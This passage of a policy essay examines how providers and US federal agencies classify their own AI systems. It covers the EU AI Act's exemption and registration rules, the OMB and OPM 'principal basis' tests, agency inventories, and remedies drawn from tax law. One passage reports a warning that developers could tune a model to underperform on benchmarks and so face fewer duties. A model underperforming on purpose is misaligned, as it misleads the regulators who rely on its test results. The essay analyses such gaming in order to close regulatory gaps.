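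It will be hard to prove why a provider misclassified a system. If a company expected its product to be high-risk but wrote a plausible assessment saying otherwise, an authority would need something like an internal email to show its purpose. A company that honestly misread the rules gets a chance to comply first, which is fair because the rules are hard to apply. But a company that misclassified its system deliberately may get the same chance if its lawyers are careful. Whether this makes misclassification worth the risk also depends on how likely authorities are to check.

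### Why registration stayed and the deadlines moved

In November 2025, the Commission proposed ending the registration of exempted systems. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that posed no significant risk, and that providers would still have to keep their written assessments. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities advised against the change because it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim exemptions they were not entitled to.

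Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the registration duty. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Authorities can use a written assessment in a company's files only if they know to ask for it. Article 80 lets them use the database to decide what to check, and the Commission encourages customers to consult it before buying.

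The legislators shortened the form. A provider must still state which of the four conditions it relies on, but it no longer has to summarize why its system qualifies or list the countries where the system is available. Someone searching the database for hiring tools might therefore learn that a company considers its product "preparatory", but not what the company thinks the product prepares for or why it thinks the effect is small. National authorities can still request the full reasons, but rejected applicants and researchers can't.

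The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which would have started to apply on 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original date. The main reasons the legislators gave were that countries had been slow to set up their authorities and that the technical standards companies need were not ready.

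European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest.

The postponement covers the classification rules and the main duties, but not Article 80 or the registration provision. Those two provisions have formally applied since August 2026, although they have little effect until the rules they depend on also apply.

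The delay may still have an effect after it ends. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply, the Act covers that system only once its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, later copies of the same type and model benefit too. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk duties for years if its provider leaves the design alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. AI products tend to change often, so many will probably lose this protection, but it could also give providers a reason to delay improvements.

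### Whether providers should classify their own systems

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that lobbying by technology companies and member states weakened the EU AI Act. In Wachter's view, the Act relies too much on companies certifying themselves, gives regulators too little power to investigate, and contains overly broad exceptions. The exemption in Article 6(3) is one such loophole, because the company that would pay to meet the high-risk requirements also judges whether its own system is exempt from them.

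This criticism also applies to providers that don't claim the exemption. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently require an assessment by an outside body, so a provider that accepts the high-risk label for a hiring tool still certifies its own compliance. If it claims the exemption instead, it avoids the work of testing, documenting and monitoring the tool, but neither route requires an independent assessment before the sale.

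One argument for self-assessment is that the products that qualify can pose little risk. The Commission's examples include software that schedules interviews, acknowledges applications and checks a lawyer's membership of a bar association. Requiring a full risk management system for a scheduling tool would be wasteful. Even a false result from the membership check should do limited harm if staff follow it up, as the Commission's example assumes.

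Review capacity is also scarce. Suppose an authority can examine 50 systems a year and providers claim 1,000 exemptions, 50 of them wrong. Reviewing every claim before sale would take 20 years, mostly spent on harmless tools. Self-assessment lets those tools go on sale while the authority looks for the 50 wrong claims.

But scarce capacity also weakens the checks meant to keep self-assessment honest. If the authority picked its 50 systems at random, it would find only two or three bad claims a year. To find more, it has to spot suspicious claims in the database. The summary of reasons would have helped with that, but legislators removed it from the form, which spared each provider from submitting a few sentences it had already written. The authority can still get the full assessments, but its staff must request and read them one by one.

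The draft guidelines answer part of Wachter's objection, because the profiling rule and the narrow reading of each condition exclude most scoring and ranking tools. They do less about software that affects what a file contains without openly evaluating anyone, such as a program that summarises an application and leaves out a relevant qualification. The Commission's reasoning about hidden or "less useful" documents implies that such a program should not count as procedural, but its provider decides first and may treat it as simple formatting.

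The Commission must remove any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain the Act's level of protection. It can add or modify conditions if similar evidence shows that the systems involved are harmless. Very little such evidence can exist yet, because providers have hardly begun to claim exemptions. Once they do, the most useful evidence will be in the written assessments, which only the providers and the authorities can read.

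## Government purchasing: AI that arrives without an AI review

The EU AI Act lets the company that sells a system judge its risk. In the US federal government, the agency that uses the system makes that judgment. The agency can review an AI product when it buys the product and again when staff put it to a particular use. AI can bypass the first review if it comes inside ordinary software, and the second if the agency concludes that an official, not the software, supplies the basis for a decision.

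The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, wrote the current rules for both checks in April 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers purchases and says an agency must work out how it is likely to use a product and what the contract should require. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers use, including AI that the agency built itself or already owned. Neither memo covers national security systems.

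### "A principal basis"

Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect". The effect can be on a person's civil rights, privacy, or access to things like housing, credit and jobs. It can also be on critical government services, health, public safety or the government's strategic assets. OMB says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

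OMB presumes that AI uses in 15 categories are high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, allocating care under public insurance, forecasting crime, assessing asylum seekers, deciding on benefits and screening job applicants. To rebut the presumption, an official sends the agency's chief AI officer a written explanation of why the use doesn't meet the definition. Nobody outside the agency has to approve this finding, but the chief AI officer must show it to OMB on request and the agency must publish a summary. The chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time.

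The presumption is weaker than it looks because OMB's list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the same test as in the definition. An agency that thinks its tool is not a principal basis could argue that the presumption never applied and skip the written explanation.

Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) traces the phrase to the 2024 memo that M-25-21 replaced. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes that memo's test instead as covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Both are right, because the 2024 memo used the first phrase in its definitions and the second in its lists of presumed uses. A tool that ranks job applicants easily fits the second phrase, but an agency can dispute whether it fits the first.

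In a footnote to M-25-22, OMB gives another definition of high-impact AI, as "the primary basis" for a decision, and attributes this wording to M-25-21. A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis, so purchasing staff who rely on the footnote may classify too few products as high-impact.

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, its data and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and collect feedback. Affected people should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

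Pilots are exempt from these practices if they have "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. OMB doesn't say how large or long a pilot can be. For AI beyond the pilot stage, the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver yearly, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Langevin considers this standard more permissive than the 2024 one.

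### The federal hiring memo

On 27 August 2026, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied the "principal basis" test to recruitment. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM wanted to reassure "overly cautious" agencies that had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) concludes that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. OPM says human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool. The test is whether the official's own review supplies the justification for the decision.

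Suppose 300 people apply for an accounting job, and a tool flags 120 as unqualified for having too few college credits in accounting. If an official opens each transcript, counts the credits and cites the transcript in the file, the transcript justifies the rejection and the use is typically not high-impact. If the official copies the tool's sentence into the file without checking it, the agency should treat the tool as high-impact.

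| What the AI does | Typically not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a job announcement | An official reviews, revises and adopts it | The official adopts it without a substantive, documented review |
| Summarises applications against minimum qualifications | The official reviews the whole file and decides on that basis | Officials in practice just ratify the output |
| Recommends whom to reject | The official records an independent conclusion that cites the application | The recorded reason only restates the AI's |
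| Scores or ranks applicants | The official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace or review how the AI reached the score |

For a presumed use such as résumé screening, the agency must document the facts that rebut the presumption. OPM supplies model wording, with a blank for the review steps and a checkbox for the conclusion. It advises agencies to revisit the finding if the tool or workflow changes, or if an audit shows that the review isn't working as described.

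The finding exempts the agency from the minimum practices in M-25-21, including the impact assessment and its independent review. Hiring law still requires the agency to show that its selection criteria relate to the job, check that the tool applies veterans' preference correctly, and keep each hiring action open to audit. Applicants also keep any existing right to have an adverse finding reconsidered.

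OPM's test is much better than asking whether a human signed, but it checks whether a decision was justified, not whether the tool influenced it. A tool can persuade an official to reject an applicant they would otherwise have accepted, and the file may still justify the rejection. OPM comes close to testing influence when it asks agencies to ensure that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents. But it only asks them to check a sample of outputs for accuracy, not to run a blind comparison.

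Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But Anex-Ries found it striking that AI could summarise and recommend candidates, greatly affecting who gets hired, without being subject to the minimum practices.

At ten minutes per application, a careful review of all 300 files would take 50 hours, which removes much of the reason for buying the tool. OPM wants agencies to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, so officials will be under pressure to read less. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department considers such oversight unsustainable with the department's remaining staff.

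Auditors may find it hard to check afterwards whether the official or the AI did the reasoning. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A summary that an official relied on may well be a record, but agencies can destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next document. An auditor who has the official's written reason but not the AI's can't tell whether the official copied it. OPM's requirement that hiring actions stay auditable should discourage agencies from destroying the AI's output, if they take the requirement to cover it.

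### What a contract has to require

Brookings found that 72% of federal AI uses in full operation involved contractors, among those with information about who developed them. The contract therefore often determines whether an agency can test the AI it uses.

Under M-25-22, staff from areas such as purchasing, privacy and civil rights should help plan an AI purchase. They identify foreseeable uses and make an initial finding on whether any would be high-impact. Where feasible, the agency tells bidders about that finding and tests their products before choosing one.

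The contract must let the agency regularly evaluate the AI on data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles what the system will handle in practice. The vendor must give the agency the access and time to do this. The contract must also bar the vendor from training commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without consent, limit the cost of switching suppliers, and ensure compliance with the minimum practices for any high-impact use.

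OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, December 2025) added contract terms for large language models. It carries out an executive order that requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, system or data. An agency should be able to end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. These documents may help a hiring office understand a model's limits, but they don't show how accurately the model screens résumés. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

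### Five routes around the purchase check

A vendor can switch on AI features in software that an agency already owns. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to extend them. If a vendor adds a "summarise" button halfway through an older contract, there is no purchase to review. OMB suggests that agencies consider making vendors give notice of new AI features, but doesn't require it. M-25-21 still applies once staff use the button, so the agency depends on someone noticing the new feature.

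M-25-22 does not cover common commercial products, even when they are new. A product is exempt if it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects grammar would probably be exempt, but probably not if the agency used it mainly for its AI. The Department of the Interior (2026) has copied this two-part test into its own purchasing policy. M-26-04 narrows the gap a little by requiring agencies to also ask about language models built into other software they buy.

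Agencies use AI that arrives this way. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that some agencies' separate lists of commercial AI included features built into Adobe programs and iPhones. The lists contain too little detail to show whether anyone used these features to judge people.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 widespread uses collectively. These include drafting documents, sorting emails and summarising a "virtual meeting or interview". An agency must list any high-impact use individually, but if it decides that summaries of job interviews are not a principal basis for hiring, it could report them only collectively. The EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) provides the two kinds of report as separate files.

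Agencies can start using AI through free or very cheap trials before anyone plans a full purchase. In August 2025, the government's central purchasing agency announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. M-25-22 does not exempt low-priced purchases, but it has no rule for free trials, and a trial without a solicitation may fall outside the memo. Under M-25-21, a trial can be an exempt pilot only if the chief AI officer certifies it. M-26-04 exempts language models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, although OMB expects agencies to check them before use.

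OMB's purchase rules have no minimum dollar value, but they are written for formal procurements with a solicitation, competing proposals and a team of specialists. An office that pays for a $20 monthly subscription with a government card may have none of these. OMB lets agencies match their effort to a purchase's complexity and risk, so a quick check could be enough if the cardholder knows to ask for one.

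Contractors can also use AI to deliver a service. Suppose an agency hires a firm to investigate workplace complaints, and the investigators use a chatbot to summarise the testimony. If the contract neither requires nor mentions AI, M-25-22 treats this use as "incidental" and does not apply. The agency receives what looks like a human investigator's report. OMB expects vendors to use AI in ways agencies don't anticipate, and asks agencies to consider requiring disclosure. Agencies must also set privacy terms for contractors that process personal information with AI.

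M-25-21 has no exclusion for incidental use by contractors. If the chatbot's summary became a principal basis for disciplining an employee, the rules on high-impact AI could apply, but the agency would first have to know that the chatbot existed.

### What the 2025 inventories show

Agencies outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community must publish yearly lists of their AI uses. The 2025 lists contain 3,611 uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the increase over 2024 as 105%, while Brookings gives 69%, because they use different 2024 totals (1,757 and roughly 2,130). Some of the growth reflects better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

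Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12.3%, as high-impact. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has decided are not. Agencies therefore exempted about a fifth of these 555 uses from the stricter practices. Many relied on the "principal basis" test, according to Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, who told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, said it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

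Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained the label. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, such as sorting threats reported to FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of the changes may have been correct, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how officials use the tools.

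The public can't always see the safeguards for AI uses labeled high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risk management. This is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of missing tests, because an agency may have tested a system and left the field blank. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not finished their required assessments.

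Several agencies changed their lists around April 2026, the deadline for complying with the minimum practices or stopping use of the AI. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. The timing is suspicious, though the deadline also gave honest agencies a reason to check their classifications. In September, an inspector general said the Small Business Administration needed to classify high-impact uses better, FedScoop reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

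### Risky systems that are not AI

These inventories leave out software that agencies don't consider AI. *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how risky such software can be. It examined 163 automated systems that state agencies in New South Wales, Australia, were using or developing in early 2024. The list of systems came mainly from a survey for the state's ombudsman that covered simple automation as well as AI. The list did not include police systems.

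One researcher read a short description of each system and rated it three times, weeks apart. The ratings covered whether the system was high-risk under the EU AI Act, whether it posed "potentially elevated risk" under the state's own framework, and whether it met the EU's definition of AI. The descriptions were detailed enough to settle the last two questions for 113 systems. Of these, 49 posed potentially elevated risk, but 29 of those were not AI under the EU definition. A framework that used that definition would exclude about 60% of the systems with potentially elevated risk.

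Most of the 29 followed fixed rules written by people. One used a partly automated decision tree to classify prison inmates, and another processed food business licences in bulk. The American rules have the same gap, because M-25-21 excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". If the hiring office in the earlier example replaced its AI tool with a fixed rule rejecting anyone who entered too few credits, no AI review would be needed, even if the rule turned away the same 120 people.

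The two risk tests also give different results for some systems. Among the 104 systems that the researcher could rate on both, the state's test would miss 10 of the 35 that the EU treats as high-risk, and the EU's would miss 18 of the 43 that the state treats as elevated risk. Like M-25-22, the state framework exempts widely available commercial applications unless the agency trains or customises them.

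These numbers are rough. A second researcher rechecked the state risk rating for 34 systems and agreed on 18, or 53%, compared with about a third expected from guessing. In most of the disagreements, one of the two researchers could not tell which rating applied. Nobody rechecked which systems counted as AI. The state's definition of AI is also broader and vaguer than the EU's, so its framework may cover some of the 29. Bello y Villarino and colleagues stress that the systems may be well run and that the study did not measure harm.

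Simple automation can still do serious damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple income averaging to demand welfare repayments that people did not owe. Requiring review of every risky automated system would raise the number reviewed in this sample from 20 to 49, but would leave out the 64 systems that posed little risk.

### Speed against review

Supporters of lighter purchasing rules argue that slow buying also does harm. In a White House announcement (2025), federal IT official Greg Barbaccia blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the money becomes available, and Brookings points out that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. A model that an agency spent 18 months approving would now be far behind what its staff can use at home.

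If the approved tool is late or poor, staff may turn to a personal chatbot account. The agency then has no contract that bars the company from training on its data, no right to test the model and no entry in its inventory. Quickly approving a decent product could protect the public more than a thorough review that staff bypass. A full assessment of a $20 subscription could also cost far more than the subscription.

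Part of the case against light rules is that an agency has much more bargaining power before it depends on a product. A vendor that wants a contract has a reason to agree to independent tests and notice of new features. An agency that skips the purchase check because the software seems harmless may have no right to the information it needs when someone later proposes a riskier use.

Light purchasing rules also leave agencies with more to check when they use the AI, and those checks depend on each agency's staff. Langevin describes a small agency that supervises offenders and was still developing its procedures for high-impact AI, while the Department of Homeland Security already had its own framework. The problem predates the current rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies.

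A strict check at purchase would be of limited help with a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can foresee everything that thousands of employees will ask it to do. An agency might buy one to draft emails and reasonably classify that use as low-risk. If a manager later pastes in job applications and asks whom to interview, M-25-21 requires the agency to assess the new use. But the chief AI officer will find out about it only if the manager reports it or someone checks the logs.

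## Ways to close the gaps, and what they cost

Companies and agencies often classify their own AI tools, and authorities check few of those classifications. A company that considers only money will compare the cost of stricter review with the cost of lighter review plus the fine it risks. This comparison helps show which remedies could change its choice.

### When the light channel pays

Let H be the cost of the heavy channel, L the cost of the light one, p the chance that an authority catches a company wrongly using the light channel, and F the penalty. The heavy channel costs H, while the light one costs L plus, on average, p times F. The light channel is therefore cheaper when:

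p < (H − L) / F

Suppose H is €400,000, the highest estimate Yew and colleagues cite for making a system comply with the EU AI Act. Suppose also that L is €20,000 and F is €15 million, the Act's fixed cap for breaches of the high-risk duties. The company saves €380,000 by choosing the light channel. That is about 2.5% of the fine, so the company gains on average if authorities catch fewer than about one offender in 40. These figures are illustrative and leave out harm to the company's reputation, which could cost more than the fine.

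The 2.5% threshold assumes that every company caught pays the maximum fine of €15 million. An authority could exceed that threshold by inspecting 50 of 1,000 exempted systems at random, which is 5%. But the Act fines misclassification itself only if the provider did it to circumvent the rules. Other providers first get an order to comply. Suppose authorities can prove that purpose in one case in ten, and every company they catch must also pay for the heavy channel. Getting caught then costs €1.9 million on average, and the threshold rises to 20%. If authorities can never prove the purpose, the threshold is 95%, because a company that gets caught has wasted only the €20,000.

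Small companies face a lower cap. One with €10 million in turnover can be fined at most €300,000, less than the €380,000 it saved. An order to comply may matter more to the company than the fine.

Inspecting more companies also has a limit. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that providers keep details of their data and training private, so a regulator has to judge a model from samples of its behaviour, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. If tests wrongly fail 4% of compliant companies and correctly fail 6% of noncompliant ones, breaking the rules raises a tested company's chance of failing by only two percentage points.

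Inspections do not deter a company that stays within the letter of the law. It faces no penalty, so F is zero and the company gains by using the light channel whenever that channel is cheaper. To change that, lawmakers have to alter the rule or narrow the difference in cost.

| Measure | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties triggered by effect | F applies to relabelling that was lawful before | Someone has to judge the effect |
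| Presumption of coverage, with written rebuttal | Raises L and p | Companies can copy standard wording |
| Public register of exemptions | Raises p | Works only if someone reads it |
| Labels of origin | Raise p | Labels get lost or ignored |
| Blind samples after deployment | Raise L and p | Small effects need large samples |
| Reclassification when use changes | F applies again after an old exemption ends | Repeated reviews |
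| Duties on the supplier | A second company faces its own F | Suppliers can't foresee every use |
| Cheaper compliance | Lowers H | Can become a cut in protection |

### Duties that follow the effect

California's privacy regulator considered a broad effect-based rule before it settled on a narrow one. In March 2024, its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024) covered a score that a human reviewer used as a "primary factor" in a significant decision. The draft excluded spreadsheets, calculators and similar software only if they did not make the decision or substantially facilitate it. In the draft's own example, a company that used spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss would have been subject to the rules.

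The California Privacy Protection Agency's final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The agency also deleted its references to AI, and a commenter worried that companies would escape the rules by calling their algorithms "AI". The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making in this way, so renaming software doesn't exempt it. A company can still avoid the rules by adding a qualified human reviewer.

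Companies have a reason to lobby over the threshold. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed policies that cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. An AI ranking of applicants could greatly affect who gets an interview without meeting that standard.

Outsiders rarely have the evidence to prove that an AI tool influenced a decision. A presumption of coverage, as in Colorado's draft rules and the federal policy on high-impact AI, addresses this by making the organisation that uses the tool explain why that use should be exempt. Writing the explanation takes effort, and an auditor can later compare it with what staff did. But an organisation can paste the same paragraph into every file, and the federal hiring memo supplies model wording.

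Lawmakers could ask employers for evidence from blind samples instead of a statement. Small employers may have too few applicants for blind sampling, so the law could let them rely on judgements that staff recorded before seeing the tool's output.

### Registers and labels of origin

A public register, like the EU's database of exempted systems, lets journalists and competitors do some of the checking. Registering costs little. The main objection is that a register deters only companies that expect someone to read it, and that those with the worst claims have the most reason to stay off it. An AI law could address this by doubling the fine when a company never registered its exemption. US tax law does something similar for transactions that lack economic substance. The penalty is 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts.

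Labeling AI outputs with their origin would help with records. Software could store a prediction such as "14 days" with the model's name and version, the date, the likely range and the prediction's purpose, and pass these details on whenever another system copies the number. California's requirement to keep the AI's first draft of a police report has a similar aim.

Both the sending and the receiving software need a place for the label, so one old system in the chain can remove it. Busy readers may also stop noticing labels that appear on everything. Even if readers ignore the label, an auditor could use it to find every patient whose file contained a prediction and check how often payments stopped on the predicted day.

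### Checks after deployment

A company can prepare its product for a pre-sale test. Volkswagen installed "defeat devices" that reduced its cars' emissions during testing, and Yew and colleagues warn that developers could similarly adjust a model to do badly on benchmarks, so that it looks less capable and is subject to fewer duties. A blind sample, in which staff decide some real cases without the tool's output, is harder to game because it measures what happens in ordinary use.

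Hiding a good prediction may harm the people in a blind sample. This concern is serious if the tool has been shown to work, but most organisations that rely on the lighter-review channel have no such evidence. They can also keep the sample small and stop early if people do worse without the tool. A greater practical problem is that a company may not want to know how much its tool influences decisions, since evidence of strong influence could bring duties it now avoids. Few companies are likely to run blind samples unless a law requires them or offers something in return, such as a lighter audit.

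Reclassification deals with tools that change after their first review. Under the EU AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. Yew and colleagues suggest that a customer might steer a model with written prompts instead of retraining it, and then claim it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. A trigger based on results would close this loophole. The customer could run the old and new versions on the same cases, and repeat the review if refusals changed by more than a limit set in advance.

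A trigger based on the model's results would miss a change in how those results are used. When the 14-day prediction is used for payment instead of planning, the model's output doesn't change. The law would also need a trigger for a new purpose or recipient.

### Suppliers and cheaper compliance

Each company in a chain can say that another is responsible. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft, which has deflected responsibility for telling students about their data by arguing that the school controls it. Supplier duties address this by requiring the company that knows the model best to share its test results and the model's limits, whatever it calls the product. However, a supplier can't foresee every use, and a small one may be unable to investigate its customers. The duty is easier to defend if it covers only uses that the supplier promotes or knows about. But a supplier could then avoid learning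 about uses, so the law would also have to cover those the supplier could easily have discovered, for example from its own support requests.

Lowering H works without catching anyone. If the heavy channel cost €100,000 instead of €400,000, the 20% threshold in the example with rare fines would fall to 5%, which an authority would just reach by inspecting one exempted system in 20.

California reduced the work its risk assessments require in two ways, with different effects on protection. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a business may reuse a risk assessment it wrote for another law, such as Colorado's privacy act, if it adds whatever is missing. This saves work without removing any requirements. The agency also removed items from the assessment, including questions about the quality of personal information and certain safeguards for accuracy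 and non-discrimination. It estimated that this and other cuts would reduce the hours per assessment by 10%, but they also reduce what a business has to consider.

Lawmakers could also add categories between light and heavy regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while legal thresholds set discrete boundaries. If a product just over the line costs €380,000 more than one just under it, companies near the line have good reason to argue about where their products fall. A middle category with moderate duties would make each step smaller, but it would also create a second boundary to argue about.

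### What Yew and colleagues recommend

Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to consider clarifying the scope of the EU AI Act, so that companies can't avoid it by adding a layer of people or ordinary software to a system, or by hiding the system's connection to the EU market. They also mention a more drastic proposal from other scholars to turn the law into an "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" that also covers software that follows fixed rules, but they think it may lack public support.

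For exemptions, they suggest technical standards. A standard could specify exactly what a company must publish before its model counts as open source, so that a model too expensive for others to run would not qualify. For risk categories, they suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to assess risks. They also want standards for choosing meaningful benchmarks and for counting the computing power used in training when a developer spreads it across many machines.

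The recommendation on scope is the most useful against a reviewer who adds nothing, because it makes a penalty possible where none existed. The Commission's draft guidelines already do part of this, since under them human review of the output doesn't lower a system's risk class. Standards are less suited to this because they can describe how to meet a duty but can't easily extend the Act to a product that its text leaves out. Most of the standards for high-risk systems are also unfinished.

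Independent assessment would stop companies from grading themselves, but it would also raise costs for honest providers. The Act's preamble recommends limiting it for now because certifiers lack experience. Yew and colleagues offer their recommendations for use "if so desired", since loopholes may be inherent in written law and sometimes lead to useful innovation.

### Affirmative reasons and the "fourth settlement"

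*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes changes to how American courts review government agencies that use AI. In Caputo's account, the law has settled three times on a balance between expert government and public control. Expert commissions came with the railroads, general rules on agency procedure followed the Depression, and courts later deferred to agencies on complex science. The procedures that built up also made government harder to understand. Caputo sees a chance for a fourth settlement in which AI could help courts, Congress and the public check complex decisions without forcing agencies to become simple.

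People can't yet read a model's reasons from its internal workings, so Caputo's main proposal is a new kind of dossier on each AI system an agency relies on for rules or individual cases. It would record how well the system performs, who is responsible for it, and whether the staff who review its output use their discretion in practice. If an update significantly changed outcomes, the agency would have to give notice and explain the change. An agency that passed defined audits, including independent verification, would get some deference from the courts, though a challenger could still point to specific flaws.

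In a short passage on automation bias, Caputo suggests that for the highest-stakes decisions, an agency could require officials to justify the result themselves instead of just accepting or rejecting the AI's output. He calls this a proof of work. An official who has to write three paragraphs on why a disabled person does not qualify for benefits must at least open the file, so signing off without review takes more effort.

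But the official can read the AI's answer first and then find reasons for it. Caputo acknowledges elsewhere in the article that people often can't report what influenced them, and that experienced officials learn to write documents that survive review. An official could also have a language model write the three paragraphs. The requirement would be much stronger if officials had to record their reasons before seeing the output, at least in a sample of cases.

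Caputo also wants agencies to monitor how often officials override the AI. This measure has the same weakness as the follow rate, because officials rarely need to override a good tool. His related proposal is to check for approvals that come faster than anyone could read the file, which are better evidence that no real review took place.

More paperwork could make government worse. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision of the American air quality standard for fine particles, in which changing one number took three years and a 200-page preamble. He expects audits to be cheaper because an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, but he says the proposal fails if audit costs grow in line with the complexity of the models. No agency has tried it, so whether costs would grow that way is unknown. The proposal also would not cover private insurers and employers.

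### What tax and customs rules show

Tax authorities have decades of experience with schemes that follow the letter of a law but defeat its purpose. Since 2004, British law has required the disclosure of marketed tax avoidance schemes, which creates something like a register of exemptions. Tax Research UK's *HMRC's failure* (2012), a critic's post about a National Audit Office report, pointed out that the number of schemes in use was still rising eight years later. Disclosure alone evidently did not stop the practice, though nobody knows how many schemes there would have been without it.

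Parliament then added stronger measures. In 2013 it passed a general anti-abuse rule, which lets the tax authority, HMRC, cancel the tax advantage from arrangements that nobody could reasonably consider a reasonable course of action. From 2014, HMRC could make users of disclosed schemes pay the disputed tax up front, so they no longer gained from a long dispute.

HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) estimates that avoidance lost £0.7 billion in 2023–24, about 1% of all unpaid tax. Marketed schemes accounted for £0.2 billion of this. The low figure is consistent with the rules working, but it is weak evidence that any particular rule did, because HMRC had just changed its method in a way that reduced avoidance's share and rates its estimate for marketed schemes as very uncertain. HMRC separately counts disagreements over what the law means, which make up 12% of unpaid tax. Many disputes over AI labels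 would probably belong in that larger group.

HMRC seems to rely more on prevention than it used to. According to TaxWatch (2025), preventive work accounted for 41% of the revenue HMRC credited to compliance in 2024–25, up from 29% in 2020–21. That category includes reminders and taxpayer education as well as closing loopholes, so it doesn't show how much the loophole rules contributed.

Judgements about substance can be slow, as they are in customs law. Ford began shipping its vans with temporary seats in 2009 and settled in 2024. An AI vendor could release many versions of a model in those 15 years. About half of the $365 million Ford paid was penalties. If the other half was roughly the duty it had avoided, the scheme would have been profitable whenever the chance of getting caught was below about 50%. Chrysler paid no penalty for counting the PT Cruiser as a truck, and regulators closed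 that route by rewriting the category. Neither outcome shows how many other companies changed their plans.

### Vague rules, busy reviewers and harmless tools

Critics of effect-based rules say companies can't know in advance whether the rules cover them, but purpose-based rules are not very clear either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act leaves part of the risk assessment to providers and the organisations that use their systems. It finds no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's original impact assessment or in Commission guidelines up to 2025.

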